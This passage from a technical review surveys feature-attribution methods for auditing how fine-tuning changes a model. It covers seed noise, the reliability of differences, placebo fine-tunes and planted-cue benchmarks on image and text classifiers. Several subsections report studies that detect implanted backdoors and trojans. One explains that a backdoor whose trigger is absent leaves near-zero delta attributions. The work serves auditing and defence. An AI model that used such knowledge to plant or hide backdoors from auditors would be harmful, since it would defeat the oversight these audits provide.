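for every input $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $\delta$ is zero, the model is linear in that neighbourhood. Ghitu and colleagues note that typical values are extreme even for small image networks trained without regularization.

Attributions in language models also change under ordinary rewording, not just under the deliberate changes in Ghorbani's definition. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compares the sets of most important tokens before and after trivial edits to ten prompts. The Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.45 means that they share about 62% of their tokens. These are older models and a small sample.

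*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) describes a method for locating the parts of a conversation that contributed to a safety failure. After the researchers paraphrased each user turn and left the assistant's turns alone, the method's F1 score for finding the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged turns that are right with the share of right turns that the method flags.) Its F1 score for finding the relevant passages fell less, from 91.4 to 88.0.

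An audit gives both models the same prompt, so rewording can't by itself create a difference between them. But the size of the difference can depend on the wording, which limits how far a finding applies. If the score for "mild" rises by 0.12 in one wording of the headache question and by 0.02 in nine others, the first result is weak evidence about headache questions in general. The auditor can compute the delta attribution for each wording and report the spread.

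### Rerunning SHAP or LIME

Integrated gradients and occlusion give the same scores every time if the model, input and baseline are fixed. SHAP's usual estimators and LIME rely on random samples, so their scores vary from run to run.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation on credit and income data. They kept the trained model and the applicant the same and repeated SHAP five times, each with a different sample of 100 background examples to fill in missing features. For a small transformer on a dataset with only ten features, pairs of runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the feature that ranked first overall kept its place in about 96–97% of runs.

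The scores themselves changed little between runs. Hwang and colleagues compared the distances between runs with the distances between randomly generated sets of scores, and almost none of the distances between runs exceeded that reference. The order changed because many features had such similar scores that small errors rearranged them. An auditor should therefore be wary of a finding that a word rose from third place to first unless its score also changed noticeably.

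Reducing variation between runs doesn't always make the scores more accurate. Replacing the sampled examples with cluster averages made SHAP more consistent, but on the ten-feature dataset its top three features often differed from those found with the full training data as background. These differences exceeded the random reference in 78–90% of comparisons.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples averaged, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. This requires a lot of computing time. One SHAP run for 9,000 applicants took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

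### Switching the attribution method

Krishna and colleagues called the weak agreement between methods the disagreement problem. As Sarpong and Commey argue, the methods calculate different quantities, so asking which one is right is usually the wrong question. Averaging their scores would mix those quantities, so repeated measurement doesn't remove this kind of variation.

The choice of attribution method can also affect whether a training intervention seems to have worked. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports on fine-tuning language models so that their written explanations agree better with attribution scores. Agreement improved mostly under whichever method supplied the training scores, LIME or integrated gradients. When the two methods ranked the same written explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions, they agreed on the best one only about 20% of the time.

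Some differences between methods reflect biases unrelated to the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no token or position could be informative. On sequences of periods and commas, plain gradients for ModernBERT strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but favoured periods over commas. The researchers tested six methods with ten seeds, and for every combination of model, method and dataset, the distribution of top-scoring positions varied between seeds more than random selection would produce.

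A false delta attribution can therefore have a regular pattern. If one training run happens to put more weight on the first token than another run does, the difference will appear across prompts, and averaging over thousands of them won't remove it.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, use irrelevant inputs as a reference. Some inputs in their logic tasks had no bearing on the answer, but many methods still gave them scores that were above zero or varied strongly. An auditor could do something similar by adding a meaningless reference number to a prompt and recording its delta attribution. This needs no retraining, but the auditor would have to check that changing the number does not change either model's output.

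### Method errors and real differences between models

Sampling error is a fault in the calculation, since SHAP has an exact answer for a given model and background distribution, and more samples would bring the estimate closer to it. Differences in attributions between training seeds may instead reflect real differences between the models. Suppose every harmful request in the training data contains both "secretly" and "undetected". One run may learn to refuse because of the first word and another because of the second. Both models refuse the same training requests, but a perfect attribution method should give them different scores.

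*The Attribution Impossibility* proves a general version of this for features that play symmetrical roles in the data. Exchanging two such features inside a model produces another model with the same expected loss but with their attributions swapped. This exchange is possible in neural networks because nothing in their design favours one input over another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes one arbitrary model among many equally good ones.

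Shen and colleagues interpret low agreement mainly as unreliability in the attribution methods. They assume that copies fine-tuned from the same model, with the same high accuracy, rely on comparable features. This is doubtful for speaker identification, where they acknowledge that clues may be spread over the whole recording. The "John" experiment also suggests that much of the variation elsewhere reflects real differences between the models, because LRP was almost perfectly consistent when only one word could decide the answer. Apicella and colleagues are more cautious, warning that differing attributions don't establish that two models compute their answers differently. Deleting the word from both models' inputs would help to test whether they do.

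Sensitivity to wording can have either cause. A gradient may differ between two paraphrases because the function is steeper at one of them. Both gradients are then correct, but they are poor summaries of how the model treats that kind of request.

Models trained with different seeds can really differ, but those differences are noise to an auditor who wants to know the effect of the training data. If half the runs rely on "secretly" and half on "undetected", the data led each model to rely on one of the two words, and which one was due to chance.

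### Why subtraction makes the noise worse

Psychologists have the same problem when they measure how much students improved between two tests. In classical test theory, their standard theory of measurement error, an observed score is a true score plus an error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. It equals the expected correlation between two repeated measurements with independent errors.

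Let the scores from each version of a model have variance $\sigma^2$ across words, with reliabilities $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ and a correlation $r$ between the two versions. The variance of the difference is

$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2r\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1 - r).$$

If the errors are independent, they add up to $2\sigma^2(1-\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the mean of the two reliabilities. The rest of the variance reflects true differences, so the reliability of the difference is

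$$\rho_\Delta = 1 - \frac{1-\bar\rho}{1-r} = \frac{\bar\rho - r}{1 - r}.$$

Subtraction removes what the two versions have in common and keeps the errors of both. The more similar the versions are, the larger the share of the difference that comes from error:

| Reliability of each version's scores | Correlation between versions | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
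| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

In the second row, both sets of scores are highly reliable, but half of the variation in their difference is noise. This is likely after light fine-tuning. The last row uses the seed reliability of 0.66 from the exam-question models and an assumed correlation of 0.60 between versions.

Averaging over several training runs helps. The Spearman–Brown formula, also from test theory, gives the reliability of an average of $k$ runs as

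$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* estimates that averaging two models raises the reliability of their SHAP scores from 0.66 to 0.80. By the same calculation, averaging two runs of each version would raise the reliability of a difference from 0.15 to only 0.26, and reaching 0.80 would take 23 runs of each.

These figures may be too pessimistic for two related checkpoints, because some errors are common to both. The later model inherits quirks from the earlier one, and the auditor can use the same SHAP samples for both. If the two sets of errors have equal variance and correlate at $c$, the reliability becomes

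$$\rho_\Delta = 1 - \frac{(1-\bar\rho)(1-c)}{1-r}.$$

If the reliabilities are 0.9, the correlation between versions is 0.8 and $c = 0.5$, half of the error variance cancels and the reliability of the difference rises from 0.50 to 0.75. An auditor can't assume this much cancellation and has to estimate it by repeating the whole comparison.

### Placebo fine-tunes

A reliable difference may still have nothing to do with the suspect data. Any further training can shift a model's attributions, for example by making the model more confident or adapting it to a new prompt format. Repeating the suspect training with new seeds doesn't reveal this drift, because every run includes it.

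A placebo fine-tune measures the drift. It has to match the suspect training in method, number of steps and learning rate, and its data should be as similar as possible apart from the property under study. For the headache audit, sound medical advice is a natural choice. If $\phi_A$, $\phi_B$ and $\phi_P$ are the attributions in the earlier model, the suspect model and the placebo model, then

$$(\phi_B - \phi_A) - (\phi_P - \phi_A) = \phi_B - \phi_P.$$

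The earlier model cancels out, so the evidence about the suspect data comes from comparing the two fine-tuned models. The earlier model is still useful for measuring how much ordinary training changes the scores.

*Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to edited prompts. Researchers often edit a detail in a prompt, such as a person's gender, and attribute any change in the output to that detail. But any edit may change a language model's output, so the paper compares the targeted edit with benign ones that shouldn't affect the answer. If both change the output by about the same amount, the researchers can't attribute the effect to gender.

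Training on the placebo can also change the model. Sound medical advice might teach it to take symptoms more seriously and so lower the score for "mild". The gap between the suspect and placebo models would then exaggerate the effect of the harmful advice. A second placebo on an unrelated subject would help show which model's score had changed.

### Searching through many words

Suppose the score for "mild" rises by 0.12 after the suspect training. In placebo runs it rises by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The excess, in standard deviations, is

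$$z = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.03} \approx 2.33.$$

Under a normal distribution, about 1% of placebo runs would produce a rise at least this large. If the auditor had chosen "mild" before looking at the scores, this would be fairly good evidence that the harmful advice mattered.

The evidence is much weaker if "mild" was instead the most extreme of 200 words. If each word has a 1% chance of looking this extreme by luck, about two of the 200 will on average. If the words vary independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. Scores within a prompt do affect one another, which changes the 86% but not the average of two.

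A simple correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of words. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, each word's p-value must be at most $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. This requires a rise of 3.48 standard deviations, or about 0.154, so "mild" would fail. A less strict approach accepts some false alarms and estimates how many there are. If 20 words had risen by at least 2.33 standard deviations, about two of them would probably be false alarms.

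The auditor can also use one set of results to choose the word and another to test it. For a claim about the training data, the second set should come from new training runs and not just new prompts, because the quirks of a particular seed can appear in every prompt. If three new runs raise the score for "mild" by 0.12 on average, the standard error is $0.03/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.017$ and the excess is about four standard errors. Even among 200 words, we would expect fewer than 0.01 such results by chance.

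These calculations treat the placebo average and standard deviation as known exactly. If they come from only five placebo runs, the uncertainty in both makes large deviations more likely. For the original single run, the appropriate test uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and gives

$$t = \frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.03\sqrt{1 + 1/5}} \approx 2.13.$$

The chance of a rise this large is then about 5%, and the expected number of flukes among 200 words is ten.

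## Tests on image models with known differences

A difference in attributions can be too large to be due to chance and still point to the wrong feature. Researchers can test for this with a planted change, a deliberate difference in what a model learns. For example, they might stamp a watermark on the training images of one class so that a network learns to rely on it. They then know what the attributions should show, which nobody knows for an ordinary training run. Image classifiers suit these tests because a watermark covers a known set of pixels and training many networks takes fairly little compute.

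Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test that used photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the label. That test counted attributions as correct only if they fell on the background. But a network could learn to classify the photographs accurately from either the background or the animal alone, so attributions that highlighted the animal may have been right.

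### Forcing a network to use a cue

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by making everything except the cue uninformative. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A network that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. Next, they altered the photographs whose final label was positive, for instance by adding a watermark, and left the rest unchanged. A network that reaches 95% accuracy on new photographs must be using the alteration.

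Its attributions should therefore fall almost entirely inside the region $F$ that the alteration can change. The researchers measured the share that did:

$$\text{Attr}\%(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, each with a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently assigned close to 100% of attribution to the region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. But the region covered 40% of the image on average, so randomly scattered attribution would have averaged 40%.

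The methods often detected a watermark's influence more easily in photographs that had the watermark than in those that didn't. A network can use the missing watermark as evidence for the negative class, but a method like LIME, which removes parts of the image, can hide a watermark more easily than it can create one. Language models could pose a similar problem. If training taught a model to refuse unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, the phrase's absence would cause the refusal, and the method would have no word in the prompt to score for it.

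Zhou and colleagues also computed attributions at several points during training, which is close to what an auditor does when comparing an earlier and a later model. A network could become more accurate only by using the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should have risen with accuracy. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or noisy.

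In another experiment, they raised $r$ to make the birds more informative, so that a network could rely less on the alteration. For a perfectly accurate network, Shapley values give a minimum for the alteration's share of the accuracy. If the altered region comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If it comes after the rest of the image, it raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 1. Averaging the two gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives

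$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r.$$

This minimum falls from 100% at $r = 0.5$ to 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, and plain gradients roughly followed the predicted range on photographs that contained the watermark. For the other alterations, even SHAP showed no such trend, so the size of a score was a poor guide to how strongly a network relied on the cue.

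### Telling altered networks from normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether attributions could reveal that a network was unusual at all. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same settings and different seeds, and gathered 24 altered ones. Ten of these had stark alterations, such as training on very noisy or restyled images, and most were noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs. The other 14 had subtler alterations:

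- Four learned from photographs with the number of the correct class printed in a corner. The number appeared on 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images.
- Six had a backdoor, which makes a network misclassify any image that contains a particular pattern, the trigger.
- Three never saw one of the 1,000 classes.
- One learned from photographs with blurred faces.

Let $z$ be the altered network's attribution map for an image and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the maps from the $n = 12$ normal networks. The anomaly score is

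$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $d$ is LPIPS, a distance between images that is designed to match human judgements of similarity. The denominator is the noise floor from training seeds. A score of 1 means that the altered network's map is as far from the normal maps as they are from one another. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs, and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network.

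| Alteration | Networks | Detected by integrated gradients | Detected by guided backpropagation | Detected by GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark alterations | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Class number in the corner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected all four networks that had learned from printed numbers, but only one of the six with backdoors (17%). That one detection could be luck. If backdoors had no effect on the attributions, the 12 normal and six backdoored networks would rank in random order, and a backdoored one would come first a third of the time. The result for printed numbers is much stronger, because the chance of all four networks outranking all 12 normal ones in a random order is 1 in 1,820. Both calculations assume that the altered and normal networks would otherwise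 have had similar attributions.

LPIPS compares images using the features of another network, and changing that network affected some results. Guided backpropagation detected four backdoored networks with AlexNet's features, one with VGG's and five with SqueezeNet's. Integrated gradients detected all four printed-number networks with all three sets of features.

Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so a failure is more informative than a success. Their normal networks differed only in their seeds, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30–50% of the training data, far more than an attacker trying to avoid detection would want to alter. Even so, none of the attribution methods detected a missing class, perhaps because a network trained without that class learns nearly the same features from the other 999.

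### Finding the affected images

An auditor may already know that a network is unusual and want to find the inputs it treats differently. For each of the 14 subtly altered networks, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 ordinary images and 40 affected ones, such as photographs with the trigger or from the missing class. They calculated how often a random affected image had a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%, and they treated anything from 40% to 60% as indistinguishable from chance.

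| Alteration | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 94–99% | 100% | 95–99% |
| Class number in the corner | 42–85% | 69–80% | 53–55% |
| Missing class | 46–61% | 43–69% | 58–81% |
| Blurred faces | 85% | 87% | 76% |

Integrated gradients had detected only one backdoored network from ordinary photographs, yet it almost perfectly separated images with triggers from images without them. Part of this success probably comes from the choice of target output, because each map was computed for the class its network predicted. On an image with a trigger, the backdoored network predicts the attacker's class and the normal networks usually predict the real one, so their maps are for different classes. An auditor could find the same images just by comparing the networks' predictions.

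The 42% came from the network that had seen a printed number on every training image. It is below 50%, but within the range expected by chance. Integrated gradients scored 77–85% for the other three printed-number networks, although they had less reason to depend on the number. A likely explanation is that the network with the 42% score had never seen a photograph without a number, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was much lower. If its attributions were also abnormal on ordinary images, the anomaly score could not distinguish those images from the affected ones. The same network was easy to detect as unusual.

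### False alarms and unknown cues

Integrated gradients had detected the printed-number networks using photographs that contained no number, which suggests that an auditor might discover a cue without knowing to look for it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some networks, the training images in one class had a cue with no real connection to the task: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

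The researchers then checked directly which networks used the cue. They took images that a network had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They compared attribution maps using SSIM, the structural similarity index from the 2018 randomization tests. Some comparisons were between two networks' maps. Others were between a network's map and an ideal map that highlights only the cue. These are the results for integrated gradients when the cue was the tag:

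| Maps compared | Images | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network and ideal map | With tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network and ideal map | With tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal networks (false-alarm measure) | With tag | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks (cause-for-concern measure) | Without tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog photographs, the normal network's map resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the spurious network's did (0.77 against 0.79). An auditor who saw only the normal network's map would probably conclude that that network relied on the tag. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation gave similar false positives. For integrated gradients, the black baseline may be one cause, because the method multiplies the gradient by each pixel's distance from black, which is large for a bright tag.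 The tag may also have slightly changed the normal network's output without changing its prediction. In either case, comparing the two networks' maps would help, because it would show that the highlighting on the tag was not new.

Blurred backgrounds were much harder. Even on images that contained the blur, the similarity between a spurious network's map and the ideal one was at most 0.35 for any method or task, and between 0.17 and 0.31 for integrated gradients.

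The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal networks' maps on ordinary images, to represent an auditor who doesn't know about the cue and has no images that contain it. If the maps are similar, the auditor gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not conclusively reveal an unknown cue. However, by their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.35 is weak, so the maps did differ. Interpreting that difference requires a noise floor, such as the similarity between the maps of two normal networks trained with different seeds. If that were also about 0.35, the cue would have left no visible trace, but if it were 0.7, an auditor would have good reason to investigate.

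Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the spurious network, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people less confident but didn't lead them to reject the network, even when the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The only median below 3 was 2, among people who had been warned and saw results from TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user defines with example images. Participants judged explanations of one network at a time, so the study doesn't show how people would interpret delta attributions between two networks.

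### What a classifier can find in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. For a task with a striped cue, they constructed ideal heatmaps that highlighted the shape in the image for the normal network, and the stripe wherever it would affect the answer for the spurious network. They also made heatmaps of pure noise. Neither measure could distinguish the ideal heatmaps from the noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and 0.990 on the false-alarm measure, while the noise scored 0.996 on both.

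It is surprising that random heatmaps were so similar, because Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images. The likely reason is the scale of the scores. For two patches $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. If the attribution scores are tiny compared with these constants, the ratio is close to 1 whatever the maps look like. The near-perfect values therefore don't prove that the earlier results of 0.35 were inflated. They do show that an SSIM value needs a reference from random maps or unaltered networks.

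Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a classifier to tell whether a heatmap came from a spurious or a normal network. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on integrated-gradients heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on heatmaps of new images from the other 30 of each kind. It was right 72–83% of the time on dSprites, a set of flat shapes, and 99–100% of the time on 3dshapes, a set of rendered three-dimensional objects.

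The classifier did better than chance even without the cue in the image:

| Images | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present, from the cue's class | 87–96% | 99–100% |
| Cue present, from another class | 68–92% | 98–100% |
| Cue absent, from the cue's class | 84–90% | 99–100% |
| Cue absent, from another class | 59–69% | 98–100% |

Heatmaps can therefore carry information about a cue that is missing from the image, including information that people can't see. This is evidence against the conclusion that attributions are useless for unknown cues. But the classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the cue in question. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no such set of networks, and training 200 versions of a large language model isn't feasible.

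A correct answer from the classifier also does not show what a network relies on. In the constructed example, the ideal heatmaps were identical for both kinds of network when the image came from another class and lacked the cue, so the classifier could only guess. It did better with real heatmaps, which suggests it was using other side effects of training on the altered images. A harmless change to the training data might produce similar side effects, so the method would need the equivalent of placebo fine-tunes before it could support a claim about a particular cue.

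### Comparing attributions before and after an edit

Tests that change an existing network are closer to what an auditor of fine-tuning faces. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for two epochs to implant 12 trojans, or backdoors. Four had a small picture as their trigger, four a visual style such as wood grain, and four an ordinary object such as a fork. A smiley-face emoji, for example, made the network classify 95.8% of images as a bullfrog.

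Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of the small pictures so that the network wouldn't just learn to look for sharp edges. They then gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained one of the pictures, and measured how well each method's map matched the picture's position. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector. Denain and Steinhardt interpret the result less harshly, noting that most methods did find the picture's approximate position.

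The comparison with an edge detector shows that a single attribution map can mislead, because it may highlight a conspicuous picture for reasons unrelated to the trojan. Subtracting the original network's attributions might make the trigger stand out more, but Casper and colleagues didn't test this.

*IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022) compares attributions from two networks that classify photographs of five kinds of flower. One network was trained on data in which half of the sunflower photographs carried a watermark. The method cuts each image into 16 squares, selects the five that seem most influential, and estimates their Shapley values by blurring them. It then groups squares that look alike and compares each group's average score in the two networks.

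One group was almost entirely watermarks. Its average score for the sunflower class was close to zero in the normal network but the highest of any group in the altered one. The comparison therefore identified the right feature and the right direction of change. Grouping probably helped, because the watermark appeared in random places and would have been easy to dismiss in any one photograph. Schoop and colleagues also compared a trained network with an untrained one, which had average scores near zero for every group.

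Comparing attributions succeeded here, but this is a single demonstration without an error rate, and the researchers evaluated both networks on photographs that contained the watermark. Accuracy alone already strongly suggested a difference between the networks. When the researchers put the watermark on half the photographs of every flower, the altered network's accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 91.8% on its own test set. The normal network's accuracy on the same watermarked set was 95.1%.

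They also applied the method to a difference that nobody had planted. A network trained to classify land use in European satellite images was 93.3% accurate on those images, but only 38.7% accurate on images from the United States. In the comparison, greenery received high scores when the network predicted "residential". This is a plausible explanation for the network's mistakes, but there is no known answer to check it against, so it needs a further test, such as editing the greenery out.

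### Adding a third network

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduced OSCAR, a method that uses a third network to help identify what a difference between two others means. In one experiment, they audited a network trained to predict hair colour on faces where nearly all the blond people were women. They compared it with a network trained to predict hair colour on more balanced data, and with one that predicts gender. If the audited network uses gender as a shortcut, its attributions should differ from the balanced network's in the direction of the gender network's.

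OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank across images. It then calculates a partial correlation, which measures how similar the audited network $T$ and the gender network $G$ are after removing what both share with the balanced network $B$:

$$\rho_{TG \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TG} - r_{TB}\,r_{GB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{GB}^2)}}$$

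Each $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two networks' rankings. If the other two correlations are both 0.5, an $r_{TG}$ of 0.8 gives a partial correlation of 0.73, while an $r_{TG}$ of 0.25 gives zero because the balanced network accounts for all the similarity.

For faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, heavily biased networks had partial correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The researchers then trained networks with more examples that broke the link with gender or sex. As these examples rose to 40% of the training images, the partial correlation became negative for faces and fell toward zero for X-rays. Varying the strength of the bias gives better evidence than a single comparison between a biased and an unbiased network. The partial correlations were also stable across training seeds.

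To check the regions that OSCAR identified, Achara and colleagues reweighted the audited network's internal features, reducing the influence of gender-related regions and increasing that of hair-related ones. For one face network, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the weights to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21%. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% for another, so the evidence for those regions is much weaker.

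The method doesn't require people to see the cue, which matters for chest X-rays and brain scans. But the auditor has to name the suspected attribute in advance, have labels for it, and train two more networks. The images must also line up, so that a given region covers the same part of the face or body in every image. Prompts don't line up, since the tenth word of one has no particular relation to the tenth word of another.

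### Why the input matters so much

Attribution did best in these studies when the image contained a compact, visible cue, such as a backdoor trigger or the watermark on the flowers. It did worst with missing classes, blurred backgrounds, and backdoors whose triggers were absent from the image. OSCAR handled cues that are spread out or invisible, but it was never tested on images without them, because every face and body in its images had features related to gender or sex.

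Backdoors are hard to find with integrated gradients without the trigger, because the delta attribution depends only on $D$, the change in output between the two models, along the line from the baseline to the input. A well-made backdoor changes the output as little as possible when the trigger is absent. If $D$ is zero on and around that line, every delta attribution is exactly zero. Choosing a different baseline then helps only if the new line passes through inputs that resemble the trigger.

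A network's reliance on cues like the printed numbers can be easier to detect on images without the cue. When a network can read the answer from the corner of a photograph, training puts less pressure on it to learn what the object looks like, so it may process ordinary photographs differently as well. This would explain why integrated gradients detected all four printed-number networks but only one backdoored network, although the experiment didn't test this. An auditor who finds such a difference learns that the network is unusual, but the attributions can't highlight the cue because it isn't in the image.

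If the auditor has the intervention's training examples, they are a good place to start, because they should contain whatever cue the model learned. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can add or remove it and see whether the output changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish which of their networks relied on a spurious cue. Attribution is more useful when the auditor has inputs that contain the cue but doesn't know which part of them matters. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" first, in which developers train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

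An auditor who has no inputs containing the cue has to construct them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods that generate an image from scratch to make the model produce a chosen output, and checked whether the images helped people recognize the triggers. These methods outperformed attribution despite having less information, though the researchers still saw much room for improvement.

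## Tests on language models before and after fine-tuning

A word planted in text can serve the same purpose as a watermark in an image. Experimenters add the word to training examples so that it predicts the label, then check whether an attribution method gives that word the highest score.

### Planted word rules

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, taught text classifiers three rules based on made-up words that appeared nowhere in the original data:

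- Single word: the text contains one of two made-up words, and that word determines the label.
- Word in context: the same words determine the label, but only if a third made-up word is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both words, and the label depends on which comes first.

In practice, models also learn rules that involve several words. For example, film-review classifiers have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

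To plant a rule, the researchers copied examples from a real dataset, inserted the made-up words at random positions and set the labels to match, which made the training data 20% larger. For the two-word rules, they also put single made-up words into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither word was informative alone. They used three datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. On each, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

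The ground truth here is the planted rule, and the researchers checked that the models had learned it. On new texts where only the rule predicted the label, each of these models was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed.

They measured each attribution method by its precision, the share of the rule's $k$ words that were among the $k$ highest-scoring words:

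$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{rule}_k(x)|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts, and $k$ is 1 for the single-word rule and 2 for the others. Averaged over the nine combinations of rule and dataset, the results were:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean of its components | 0.42 | 0.35 |
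| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown token (LSTM) as baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, replacing words with the unknown token | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was the best score for BERT but one of the worst for the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline did best for the LSTM but found fewer than half of the planted words in BERT.

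### How settings reverse a ranking

The top two rows of the table use the same gradients but score them differently. Each word's gradient is a vector with one number per embedding dimension, and the auditor has to turn it into a single score. Suppose the gradient is $(4, -3)$ for the planted word and $(1, 1)$ for another word. The planted word ranks first if the score is the vector's length (5 against 1.4), but second if it is the mean (0.5 against 1), because its positive and negative components nearly cancel when averaged. Bastings and colleagues think this cancellation explains why an earlier test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which used the mean, found single planted words only 12–13% of the time.

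For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched the precision of gradient times input to two decimal places on all nine tests, with either 100 or 1,000 steps, so averaging the gradient along the line from zero did not improve precision. This may be because BERT rescales its input vectors before the first layer, which could undo much of the effect of shrinking them toward zero. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which describes a safety-training method for reasoning models, also reports negligible differences between integrated gradients and gradient times input when they are used to select sensitive words in a prompt.

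Precision also depended on which model output was being explained. For BERT with the single-word rule on Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients with a mask baseline had a precision of about 0.70 for the logit but 0.27 for the probability.

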